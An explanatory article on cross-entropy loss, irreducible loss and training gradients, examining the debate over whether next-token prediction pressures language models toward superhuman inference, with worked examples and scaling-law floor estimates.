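# Irreducible loss, rare hard tokens and the training pressure toward superhuman inference

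## What do loss and gradient mean in text prediction?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large body of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The models behind today's chatbots are first trained this way.

Human writing contains many things that people cannot guess, such as telephone numbers and the results of experiments, and training penalises a model for failing to predict them. Some writers conclude that text prediction pushes a model beyond human reasoning, because a good enough reasoner could work out part of what people miss. Others reply that most of what people miss is random and that the rest is too rare to affect what a model learns. Both sides argue in terms of loss, entropy and gradients.

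### Tokens and pretraining

Before training starts, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token is usually a word or a piece of one, so "unpredictable" might become "un", "predict" and "able". The list of all possible tokens is the vocabulary. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists a vocabulary size of 32,768 for the model Mistral Large 2 and 128,815 for DeepSeek-V3.

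Pretraining is the long first stage of training. At each position in a text, the network takes the tokens so far (the context) and computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary in a single run, called a forward pass. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The training program compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, for a large batch of tokens at once, and adjusts the parameters slightly. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) pretrained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94.4 million. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and further stages of training turn it into an assistant.

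### Cross-entropy loss and its units

The loss on a token in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits. A token given a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, because 8 = 2³. The loss is 1 bit at a probability of 1/2, about 10 bits at one in a thousand, and zero if the model was certain of the token.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4 to three consecutive tokens in a text. Their losses are 1, 3 and 2 bits, for a total of 6. The model's probability for the whole phrase is the product of the three, 1/64, and the negative base-2 logarithm of 1/64 is also 6 bits. The total loss therefore measures how improbable the whole text is under the model. The average loss per token, here 2 bits, is the cross-entropy loss.

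Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which give the loss in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the token's 3-bit loss is 2.08 nats.

Loss per token depends heavily on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. Its loss is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which comes to 15 bits per token with Mistral's vocabulary and about 17 with DeepSeek's. Longer tokens also pack more text into each prediction. Researchers therefore often divide the loss by the number of bytes in the text, where a byte is roughly one English letter:

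bits per byte = nats per token ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

A typical token is around 4 bytes long, according to *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), but the length varies with vocabulary size. *Parameter Golf* (2026) reports about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 and about 3.7 for one of 8,192. A loss of 2 nats per token would be 1.20 bits per byte with the smaller vocabulary and 0.78 with the larger one, so the model with the larger vocabulary would be predicting the same text much better.

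Loss per byte is a fairer measure, but it still depends on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, and found that untrained models using them differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text. They also found that loss per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, among networks that another researcher had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. Small gaps in loss between models with different tokenizers are therefore weak evidence about ability.

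### Two parts of the loss

Take one context and let p(w) be the true probability that the token w comes next, meaning the frequency with which human authors would continue that context with w. Let q(w) be the model's probability. The model's expected loss in this context is the sum, over all tokens, of p(w) × log 1/q(w). Since 1/q(w) equals 1/p(w) times p(w)/q(w), the logarithm splits in two:

sum of p(w) log 1/q(w) = sum of p(w) log 1/p(w) + sum of p(w) log p(w)/q(w)

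The sum with 1/p(w) is the entropy of the next token. It contains no q, so nothing about the model can change it. The sum with p(w)/q(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. Averaging over all contexts gives the identity on which the whole dispute rests:

loss = entropy of the next token given the context + average divergence of the model from the true distribution

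*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss. The irreducible loss is also called the entropy floor.

A fair coin toss illustrates the difference between irreducible and reducible loss. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no extra context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. A model that assigns heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each has a loss of 1 bit per toss, all of it irreducible. A model that assigns heads a probability of 3/4 has a loss of 0.42 bits when the coin lands heads and 2 bits when it lands tails. Its average loss is 1.21 bits per toss, of which 0.21 bits are reducible.

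*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) discusses a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd devised in 1971, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Every reader knows who "they" are, so the entropy of the answer is zero. Language models of about 2016 were split roughly evenly between councilmen and demonstrators. An even split gives a loss of 1 bit, the same as the coin, but here all of the loss is reducible.

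The loss is the same in both cases. Arora and Goyal conclude that nobody can compute the reducible part from text alone, and that estimating it requires human judgement. Human judgement works for the pronoun, but much less well for a token that people fail to predict, because they would fail whether the token was random or followed from the context by reasoning beyond them. Researchers can estimate the floor indirectly from how loss falls as models grow, but this estimate has its own problems.

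A model's own uncertainty does not settle the question either, because a model can be calibrated and still miss most of the information in the context. A model is calibrated if, for example, tokens to which it gives a 70% probability appear 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model that ignored the context and always predicted each token's overall frequency would still be perfectly calibrated. Real models are close to calibrated. When these researchers corrected the calibration of 45 public checkpoints, the loss fell by less than 0.34%.

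Irreducible loss also depends on the context the model is given. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) distinguishes missing information that more context would supply, such as a fact in a database, from information that no context could supply because the right answer is a matter of taste. During training, the context is whatever came earlier in the document, so both kinds of missing information contribute to the irreducible loss. Majumdar adds that a programming task can have a definite solution while its tokens remain uncertain, because many programs with different variable names and layouts pass the same tests. A model could therefore solve every problem and still have a loss well above zero.

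The definition of entropy sets no limit on computation. Loss therefore counts as reducible if an ideal predictor could remove it, and some reducible loss is out of reach for any real predictor. A commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023), an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an extreme case: web pages that explain RSA encryption with examples in which a very long number precedes its two prime factors. The number determines the factors, so their entropy given the context is zero and all the loss on them counts as reducible, although no known method would let a network find them in one forward pass.

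### The gradient at the output

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the list of rates at which the loss would change if each number in the network rose slightly. The calculation begins at the scores. Under softmax, the loss on one token equals the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores, minus the score of the token that came. Differentiating with respect to each score gives a very simple result:

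gradient = predicted probabilities − the token that came

Here "the token that came" stands for a list with a 1 at that token and a 0 everywhere else. Training moves each score against its gradient. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1/8, the gradient on that token's score is 1/8 − 1, or −7/8, so training raises the score. The gradient on every other token's score equals that token's probability, so training lowers the score in proportion. If the model had given the right token 99%, the gradient on its score would have been only −0.01, so training changes the model very little on tokens it already predicts well.

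The token that came is a sample from the true distribution p. Averaged over many occurrences of the same context, the gradient is therefore q − p, and it is zero once the prediction is right. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, a paper about training models to predict several tokens ahead, writes the single-example gradient as a sum:

q − token that came = (q − p) + (p − token that came)

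Teoh describes q − p as prediction error, which shrinks as models improve. The remainder is sampling noise. It averages to zero, but no amount of scale or training removes it.

The table works this out for the score of "heads". A negative gradient means that training raises the score.

| Case | Model's probability of heads | Gradient if heads comes | Gradient if tails comes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
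| Fair coin | 1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 3/4 | −1/4 | +3/4 | +1/4 |
| Context shows that the coin landed heads | 1/2 | −1/2 | cannot happen | −1/2 |

When a model correctly predicts a fair coin at 1/2, each toss still pushes the score up or down by half a unit at random, and the pushes cancel on average. If the context reveals the result but the model still predicts 1/2, its loss is also 1 bit, and each example pushes the score by the same amount. These pushes don't cancel, because they go in the same direction each time the context occurs. In the dispute, "pressure" means the average push over many examples.

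An error at the output does not always produce a consistent gradient on the parameters. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the output to each parameter, where the contributions from all the tokens in a batch add up. Suppose a thousand pages each contain a different long number and its factors, and the model is wrong on every page. An adjustment that favours the right digits on one page does not help on the next unless the network already computes some quantity that varies with the answer. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) proves that parameters which yield the true next-token probabilities are a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero. Its main result is that predictors which use only a shorter stretch of the context can also be nearly stationary. A model's loss can therefore be well above the irreducible loss while the average gradient is close to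 zero. How large that gradient is compared with the noise is an empirical question.

### Four groups of tokens

For any given model, the tokens of a text fall into four groups:

1. Tokens that the model already predicts. Wang and colleagues found that a model working byte by byte had near-zero loss at many positions, with the larger losses gathered near the boundaries of word-like units. Once a long word is under way, its ending costs almost nothing.
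2. Tokens that the model misses but a person could predict with ordinary knowledge and some thought. Winograd's pronoun was of this kind for the models of 2016.
3. Tokens that only superhuman inference could predict. They follow from the context, fully or in part, by a step that no human could take with the time and tools specified. The factors of the long number are one example. Another would be a detail that depends on hundreds of faint clues spread through a document too long for any reader to hold in mind.
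4. Tokens that nobody could predict from the context, such as the toss of a fair coin.

The loss on a single token is usually of more than one kind. Suppose that at some position the model's expected loss is 3 bits, the best human predictor's is 2 bits, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Then the model could remove 1 bit by matching the best human and another half bit only through superhuman inference, while the remaining 1.5 bits are due to chance and can't be removed. The human figure depends on the conditions, because someone with a week and a library will predict better than someone who has to answer at once. Where a model already predicts better than any person, removing any of its remaining reducible loss requires superhuman inference.

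The dispute is about how large that group is and how strongly it affects the gradient. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay reads its argument as a claim about the direction of the gradient for a model of roughly human ability, whatever the lowest possible loss may be. Even a very small group can affect the gradient. If one token in a million needs some superhuman step, and missing that step adds 10 bits of loss each time, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits per token, far too little to notice on a training curve. Yet a batch as large as DeepSeek's would contain about 94 such tokens, and the full run about 33 million. Those examples would matter if they all required the same skill and the network already had some of it to build on, but they would act much like noise if each required a different trick.

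## What is claimed about pressure beyond human ability?

Writers who disagree about these rare tokens are often closer than they seem, because the statement that text prediction pushes models past human ability can mean four things:

- The loss does not bottom out at human ability. A model that predicted exactly as well as the best human would still have some reducible loss.
- The slope at human ability is above zero. For such a model, a small gain in inference would lower the loss a little.
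- The slope is strong. The push toward better inference stands out against sampling noise and against everything else that would also lower the loss.
- Training will follow the slope. A network of feasible size, trained on the text that exists, will actually acquire the ability.

One can believe that the loss keeps falling as ability passes the human level but still expect no real network to pass that level. Most of the published argument is about where the loss reaches its minimum, which is the easiest of these questions to settle.

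### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Much of the discussion is a response to *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, which Yudkowsky wrote shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. He argues that models are trained to predict text rather than imitate it, and that predicting a sentence can take more intelligence than writing it. He therefore rejects the common argument that a model has no use for abilities people lack because it only learns to imitate text that people wrote.

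Suppose you ask someone to make up random words, and they say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." This takes no skill, since any nonsense would do. Now imagine a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps read everything the speaker ever posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word is 2.3 bits. A listener who gave the word one chance in a million would have a loss of about 20 bits. The mind could imitate the speaker very convincingly, but that wouldn't mean it was only as clever as the speaker. Yudkowsky says that GPT models were not at this level.

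In the essay, Yudkowsky applies the same argument to human error. A person can misspeak without trying to, but a predictor has to model the person well enough to anticipate the particular mistake. He also contrasts language models with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes, say, fake photographs and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first network can succeed with any convincing fake, whereas a language model is scored on the probability it gave to the word actually on the page, even if other words would also have been convincing.

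Text also records things its authors never worked out. A scientific paper's results section reports what the experiment showed, and a news story reports what happened, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post, gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. People have put many such games online. A model that played chess at Stockfish's level would predict the moves better, and so have a lower loss, even though a human typed or pasted every game. The post suggests thinking of internet text as produced by the entire universe, with humans doing the typing.

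*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a mid-2026 article in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a medical example and credits the idea to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the example, doctors facing a new disease record that a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later spikes a fever. They can write this without a theory of the disease. A model predicting the words "spikes a fever" can get some way by knowing that coughs and fevers go together, but to keep improving it needs something like a theory of how the disease progresses.

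The made-up word is the weakest of these cases. The training context doesn't normally include the speaker's posting history, so most of the loss on "mongo" is probably irreducible unless the text identifies the speaker and the model has already trained on their posts. In the chess games and the case notes, the context does contain information about what comes next. These two cases are enough to show that the loss can fall below the level humans can reach, which Yudkowsky's main critic also accepts.

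### The dispute over "harder than being a human"

The critic rejected a stronger-sounding sentence near the end of Yudkowsky's essay, which calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being an actual human. The critic argues that human brains also predict what their senses will report next, and that without limits on ability, this task is as hard as predicting the internet. Physicists who helped find the Higgs boson, for example, had to predict what a complicated set of detectors and computers would register from enormous numbers of particle collisions. On this view it makes no sense to rank the two tasks by difficulty. One can only compare levels of performance, and even those give no overall ranking, because a person can't predict text as well as GPT-4 and GPT-4 can't do what a person does. Nobody concludes that a phone is more intelligent than a human because it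 can store a random 50,000-digit number that no human can remember.

Yudkowsky answered that the sentence meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He was replying to people who think imitation caps a model at the level of the people it imitates, and he did not claim that prediction is harder in principle than everything a human brain could be described as doing. The critic agreed that no such cap exists but still held that the post's argument for this was invalid.

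The argument resumed when readers later reviewed the essay. One reviewer called the reply a retreat from a bold claim to a safe one. Another defended the sentence, arguing that nearly every task has room above human performance, including chess and computing the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. The sentence is true on that reading, but we learn little from it about text prediction in particular. Training a network to compute digits of pi would also leave plenty of room for improvement, and few people would expect it to produce a general reasoner.

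### Whether there is a slope at human ability

Another reviewer of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* read it as a claim about the gradient for a model with roughly human abilities, and thought the examples made it obvious that this gradient points toward better-than-human inference. This is a stronger claim than that the loss can fall further. Some of Yudkowsky's examples provide no such gradient. In a list that pairs scrambled passwords with the originals, for instance, getting slightly better at code-breaking typically doesn't improve the prediction until the method works.

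In case notes, by contrast, a model with a third of the right theory of a disease will predict patients somewhat better than one with none of it, and a bit more of the theory will help a bit more. Results sections probably work the same way, since a slightly better grasp of chemistry should slightly improve predictions of how a reaction turned out. The slope is an average over all text, so it is above zero as long as some text rewards partial progress and better inference does no harm elsewhere. The critic in the comments did not dispute this either.

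But a model can exceed human ability in some respects and fall short of it in others. The critic describes GPT-4 as superhuman in width because it models the writing of all humanity at once. The comparison is to Amazon's recommendation system, which serves a hundred million customers better than any one person could, though a person who studied a single customer closely might still do better for that customer. GPT-4 was also worse than people at learning a pattern from a few examples. A network can lower its loss in many ways besides better inference, such as storing more facts or picking up more writing styles, and all of these draw on the same limited capacity.

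### How small the last bits are

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern (2020) tried to estimate the size of the errors that remain late in training. Gwern follows a model as it learns English, measuring the loss in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common the letters and spaces are lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Once the model knows which words tend to occur together, the loss is perhaps a little under 3 bits. At around 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and by then each further tenth of a bit takes more training than the one before.

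Much of what we would call understanding comes after that, and it hardly shows in the loss. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that picked "he" or "she" at random would make mistakes obvious to any reader, yet this adds less than 0.02 bits per character to the loss. An even guess between two pronouns adds 1 bit, which is about 0.014 bits per character when averaged over the sentence's 73 characters. Lapses in logic, such as calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later, add less than ten-thousandths of a bit per character. A 1-bit mistake adds an average of one ten-thousandth of a bit per character if it occurs once in 10,000 characters, or roughly six pages of a book.

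Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because a model that has learned all the easy regularities can improve only by learning the hard ones. The essay compares this with human lives. People handle almost all everyday actions equally well, but a single bad decision among millions can put someone in prison, so a tiny improvement in the average can matter a great deal.

Gwern argues that the last bits are valuable, but the same numbers suggest that the pressure to learn them is weak. If fixing a lapse gains less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, the average push toward fixing it is correspondingly small. Gwern's examples are also all things that people find easy. The essay takes human prediction, which it puts at about 0.7 bits per character, as the mark to reach, and argues that a model that predicted every text as well as a person could hardly be said not to understand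 it. It does not work out what would happen beyond that mark. Inferences that no reader can make would exert more pressure than Gwern's lapses only if they came up more often or if missing them added more to the loss each time. Perhaps they do, given how much text reports events that nobody foresaw, but we can't tell from Gwern's figures.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* also lists "Reasons for doubt". Gwern found the case for pretraining "logically impeccable" but unconvincing, because it resembled universal algorithms that solve artificial intelligence on paper but would need a computer larger than the universe. The signal from logical reasoning might be so faint amid the noise that learning from it would take more text than exists. The models might be far too small or have the wrong architecture. Or a model might spend all of its training absorbing facts and surface detail without ever learning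 to reason. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, persuaded Gwern that the method works. That was evidence about models approaching human ability, where the training text is full of worked examples of the relevant skills. The doubt about faint signals is stronger above human ability, where the text contains outcomes but no demonstrations of how to infer them.

### Whether training will follow the slope

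The critic of Yudkowsky's essay argues mainly from limits. Brains and networks both have a fixed amount of computation and do best by using it where it reduces error most. A capable model given a list of random numbers would do well to spread its probability evenly and use its capacity on something else. Human errors are partly systematic and partly random. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the person's faulty steps, which makes the model more like a human. Predicting random errors is like predicting lottery numbers. People would gain by predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but we can infer very little from this about what people can do. The critic argues that we can likewise infer very little about what a particular network will learn from knowing what would minimise a loss.

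Another critic argues that training may produce nothing of interest even when the best possible score is superhuman. The critic's example is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A network trained on it would win a third of its games by playing at random and would probably never do better.

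This doesn't refute the case for text prediction, because text contains problems of every degree of difficulty and a network can learn from the easier ones. However, the game does show that the argument depends on there being a path of achievable steps from the model's current state to one with lower loss.

Some people expect progress to become much harder near human level. They accept that an ideal predictor of human text would be superhuman, but argue that base models have so far improved by absorbing what people already know and how they already reason, and that this source runs out at about the level of the best human writing. In many areas of AI, progress has gone straight past human performance because the human level had no special significance for the method, as it does for a method that works by emulating people. One proponent makes an exception for abilities that belong to the training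 process itself, such as learning a language from examples, and expects developers to get beyond human level by other means, including further training on particular tasks.

A reader objected that the limit of next-token prediction is superintelligence, and that the training data includes text no human composed, such as the output of statistical programs. The proponent replied that the forecast had always allowed for some superhuman abilities in base models. The proponent expected the trend to break near human level, because the mechanism behind the gains would stop working and its replacement would probably be slower. So the two agreed that the loss can keep falling past human ability, but disagreed about how fast a real network would reach those lower losses.

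The disagreement depends partly on where a model's useful thinking comes from. Suppose we ask a model to predict how a news story turns out, and separately ask it to predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the step-by-step version gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability comes from reasoning it copied from people, which would fit the expectation of a plateau. If the direct forecast is better, the model has learned things about the world that people did not write down.

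Models can also outdo the people they learn from without any pressure toward superhuman inference. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out that people make random slips. The most common human move in a chess position may be a good one even though no player finds it every time, so a model that always plays the most likely move will beat the players it learned from. The commenter believes this happened with Maia, a family of chess networks, each trained on human games at one skill level. The weaker networks seem to play better than the people whose games they learned from.

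The boldest forecast is in *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a dialogue between the forum users dxu and habryka. In it, dxu asks whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output successfully resembled human writing. In reply, habryka strongly predicts that such a model would develop many "vastly superhuman capabilities", such as memorising more facts and predicting text better than anyone alive, and writing code much faster.

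The table sets out who asserts what. None of these texts argues that the slope toward superhuman inference is strong, and none estimates it.

| Position | Loss keeps falling past human ability | Slope there is above zero | Slope is strong | Training will follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPTs are predictors not imitators* | Yes | Yes, as a reviewer reads it | Not argued | Not argued |
| Critic in its comments | Yes | Not disputed | Not estimated | The loss alone cannot tell us |
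| *The Scaling Hypothesis* | Not the subject | Not the subject | Late gains are tiny in bits | Yes, toward human level |
| *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* | Yes | Not argued | Not argued | Expressly left open |
| AGI Friday | Yes | Yes, in the medical example | Not argued | "No clear ceiling" |
| Expectation of a plateau | Yes | Not disputed | No | Not by imitation alone |
| habryka | Yes | Implied | Not argued | Yes, for memory, prediction and speed |

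### Speed and depth

People can also do everything in habryka's examples, but they do less of it or do it more slowly. The same is true of another of Yudkowsky's examples, the rap battle. A person can take an hour to write one, and people spend hours or days on much of what they put online. GPT-4 had to predict each token of the rap battle in one forward pass, which Yudkowsky guesses is 200 serial steps, "or however many layers it's got". Commenters objected that people can improvise raps too. That is true, but nobody improvises a legal contract or a mathematical proof, and models also have to predict each token of those in one forward pass.

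An inference is superhuman in speed if a person could make it in hours but not on the spot. It is superhuman in depth if no person could make it even with months to work and a good library. Predicting the made-up word would require depth, if anything could predict it at all. Predicting the case notes would mostly require speed, because an epidemiologist with all the files and a year to study them might well arrive at the theory. Predicting results sections would require both, since experts can foresee some findings given time but will miss others however long they take. The tools available to the person also have to be specified. In the chess games, no grandmaster could match Stockfish unaided, but anyone with a copy of the program could predict many of its moves.

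Training rewards fast inference almost everywhere, because so much text is the product of slow thought. It rewards inferences beyond human ability only where the context determines something that no one could work out. Evidence that models have become faster than people is therefore weak evidence that training puts much pressure on them to make inferences that people can't.

Fast prediction doesn't always involve fast reasoning. A model may complete a famous proof because it has seen the proof many times, just as most people know that 3 × 7 is 21 without working it out. When the model can't rely on memory, a single forward pass can do worse than an ordinary person with a pencil. For example, a person could divide a 352-digit number by a 219-digit number by hand and find the remainder, though it would be tedious, but a model that had to produce the remainder at once would almost certainly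 get it wrong.

Speed could still lead to depth if a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If one forward pass did the work of an hour of human thought, a thousand tokens of written reasoning would amount to about half a working year, and longer reasoning could cover more than anyone has time for in a life. This would work only if each step built on the ones before it, and predicting the next word of someone else's text does not obviously train a model to do that.

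## How low can the loss go?

The most that superhuman inference could lower a model's loss is the gap between that loss and the irreducible loss. Researchers estimate the irreducible loss by training models of many sizes, fitting a curve to their losses and finding the level where the curve flattens. By the latest estimates, the best released model's loss on ordinary web text could still fall by anywhere from nothing to about a fifth.

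### Scaling laws with and without a floor

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of many training runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used one for language models in 2020, and it had no floor. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, give its form, which in simplified letters is

loss = (P/N^r + Q/D)^s

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the runs. As N and D grow, both fractions shrink toward zero, and so does the loss. Taken literally, the formula implies that a large enough model trained on enough data would correctly predict every recorded coin toss.

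A commenter on the post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* points to another 2020 paper, which found constant terms in models that generate other kinds of data and related them to the entropy of the data. The commenter adds that the constant is specific to the dataset, while the exponents are more informative about the model and the training method. A floor measured on one collection of text therefore may not hold for another.

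In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a law for text that did have a constant:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from too little training text. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69 nats per token as a by-product of studying how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, then used the results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

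Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have the original losses, so they recovered 245 of them from a chart in which each run was a dot and the dot's colour stood for its loss. The colour scale had 256 shades, which limited the precision to about 0.01 nats. They set aside five runs that had very little text for their size and oddly high losses. Their fit to the other 240 came out differently from DeepMind's:

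DeepMind's fit: loss = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Refit: loss = 1.8172 + 482.0/N^0.3478 + 2085.4/D^0.3658

The refitted floor has a standard error of 0.03, so DeepMind's figure lies about four standard errors below it.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the result so small that the program stopped before it had reached the best fit. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed the mistake. DeepMind's paper also rounds β to 0.28, and the more precise 0.2849 appears only in comments in the source file. For a typical run on 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term about 13% too large.

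The early stop also made the fit look far more certain than it was. DeepMind reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast the best model size grows with computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) used 115 points from a different chart in the same paper and confirmed that the range was too narrow.

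### A worked example

For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the refit gives a parameter term of 482.0 / (70 billion)^0.3478, or 0.08 nats. The data term is also 0.08 nats. Together they add 0.16 nats of reducible loss to a floor of 1.82, so about 8% of the total is reducible. DeepMind's constants as printed give terms of 0.08 and 0.16 nats, which sum to 0.25 before rounding, or 13% of the total.

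The table shows the same calculation for a smaller model, within the size range of the original runs, and for a much larger one. Each cell gives the reducible loss, the total loss and the reducible share.

| Model | DeepMind's fit as printed (E = 1.69) | DeepMind's fit, unrounded (E = 1.6934) | Refit (E = 1.8172) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 0.89 of 2.58 (34%) | 0.84 of 2.53 (33%) | 0.71 of 2.53 (28%) |
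| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.25 of 1.94 (13%) | 0.23 of 1.92 (12%) | 0.16 of 1.97 (8%) |
| 1 trillion parameters, 30 trillion tokens (far extrapolation) | 0.10 of 1.79 (6%) | 0.09 of 1.79 (5%) | 0.06 of 1.87 (3%) |

For the small model, DeepMind's unrounded fit and the refit predict the same loss to within a thousandth of a nat, although their floors are 0.12 nats apart. DeepMind's fit has a lower floor, but its larger data term makes up the difference. Training more models of this size would therefore provide almost no evidence about which floor is right.

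The two fits' predictions diverge only as the models grow. Chinchilla is somewhat beyond the range of the runs used for the fits, and the trillion-parameter model has about 60 times as many parameters and 60 times as much text as the largest of those runs. At that size DeepMind's fit predicts a loss of 1.79, which is lower than the refit's floor. Training such a model on the same text with the same tokenizer could show which fit is closer.

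### Estimates from 2026

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues needed a floor to work out how much of the reducible loss a group of models can recover by pooling their predictions. They used 96 passages of English prose from web pages collected in August 2026, so that models were less likely to have seen the text in training. Each model read up to 1,024 tokens of a passage, and they divided its loss by the number of bytes it had to predict.

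To estimate the floor, the researchers fitted curves to 28 sets of models from five families, with sizes up to about 15 billion parameters. Each family had its own curve, but all five had to flatten out at the same level. A floor of 0.317 nats per byte matched the losses best. They then refitted the curves with other floors and kept every floor that matched nearly as well, which gave a range from 0.260 to 0.352.

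Two models not used in the fit, Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, already had losses below the top of that range on the same passages (0.340 and 0.334). No predictor's average loss can be lower than the entropy, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues lowered the upper end to 0.334, giving a range of 0.260 to 0.334. If the entropy were 0.334, DeepSeek's model would already predict this kind of text as well as any predictor could, which is hard to believe.

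The reducible share for any model they tested follows from its loss and the floor:

| Model | Loss (nats per byte) | Reducible share if the floor is 0.317 | Share across the range of floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 20% | 16–34% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 13% | 9–29% |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 7% | 2–24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 5% | 0–22% |

A remainder of 5% is large compared with the skills at issue. For DeepSeek's best model it is about 0.024 bits per byte, enough for more than 200 separate weaknesses that each add as much to the loss as the lapses in logic Gwern describes. We can't tell from the floor whether fixing any of them would require superhuman inference.

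The same researchers also trained small models to predict text one byte at a time, using web pages selected for their educational quality. The largest, with 170 million parameters, had a loss of about 1.10 bits per byte in one set of runs. That is too far above any plausible floor to estimate the floor from the small models alone. The researchers therefore measured the loss of large released models with the same short contexts of at most 512 bytes, and extrapolated to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. Kimi-K2-Base had the lowest loss of the released models, at 0.638, about 7% of which is reducible by this estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which did best on the longer passages, came second at 0.682.

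In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) suggest that much of the entropy of a text comes from the way it divides into episodes, sentences and phrases. Their physics-inspired model splits a text at random points into at most four chunks, then splits each chunk in the same way, down to single tokens. The uncertainty about where the cuts fall is about 2.5 nats per token. The team also measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token for Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories.

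They chose four chunks because that number best matched the results when language models divided the stories by meaning. Children's stories fitted best with two or three chunks and modern poetry with six, and more chunks mean higher entropy. The theoretical figure of 2.5 is strikingly close to Llama's loss of 2.56, but neither number is a floor for what a model could achieve. Llama's loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the stories. A better model would lower that bound while the theoretical figure stayed at 2.5, so how closely they match depends partly on which model the team used.

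*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) treats a language as a set of grammar rules with random weights. When the weights vary enough, a few rules dominate and the output becomes fairly predictable. The theory also explains how uncertainty about the next symbol falls as the context gets longer. For English, De Giuli cites a measured uncertainty of about 1.3 bits per character with roughly 100 characters of context.

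### Why the numbers disagree

The next table gives the figures in a common unit. Those originally reported per token are rough conversions, based on an assumed four bytes per token for the two Chinchilla fits and three to four for the Reddit stories.

| Source | What the figure is | As reported | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Fitted floor, DeepMind's training text | 1.69 nats per token | about 0.61 |
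| Besiroglu and colleagues | Refit of the same runs | 1.82 nats per token | about 0.66 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Fitted floor, web text from 2026 | 0.317 nats per byte | 0.46 (range 0.38–0.48) |
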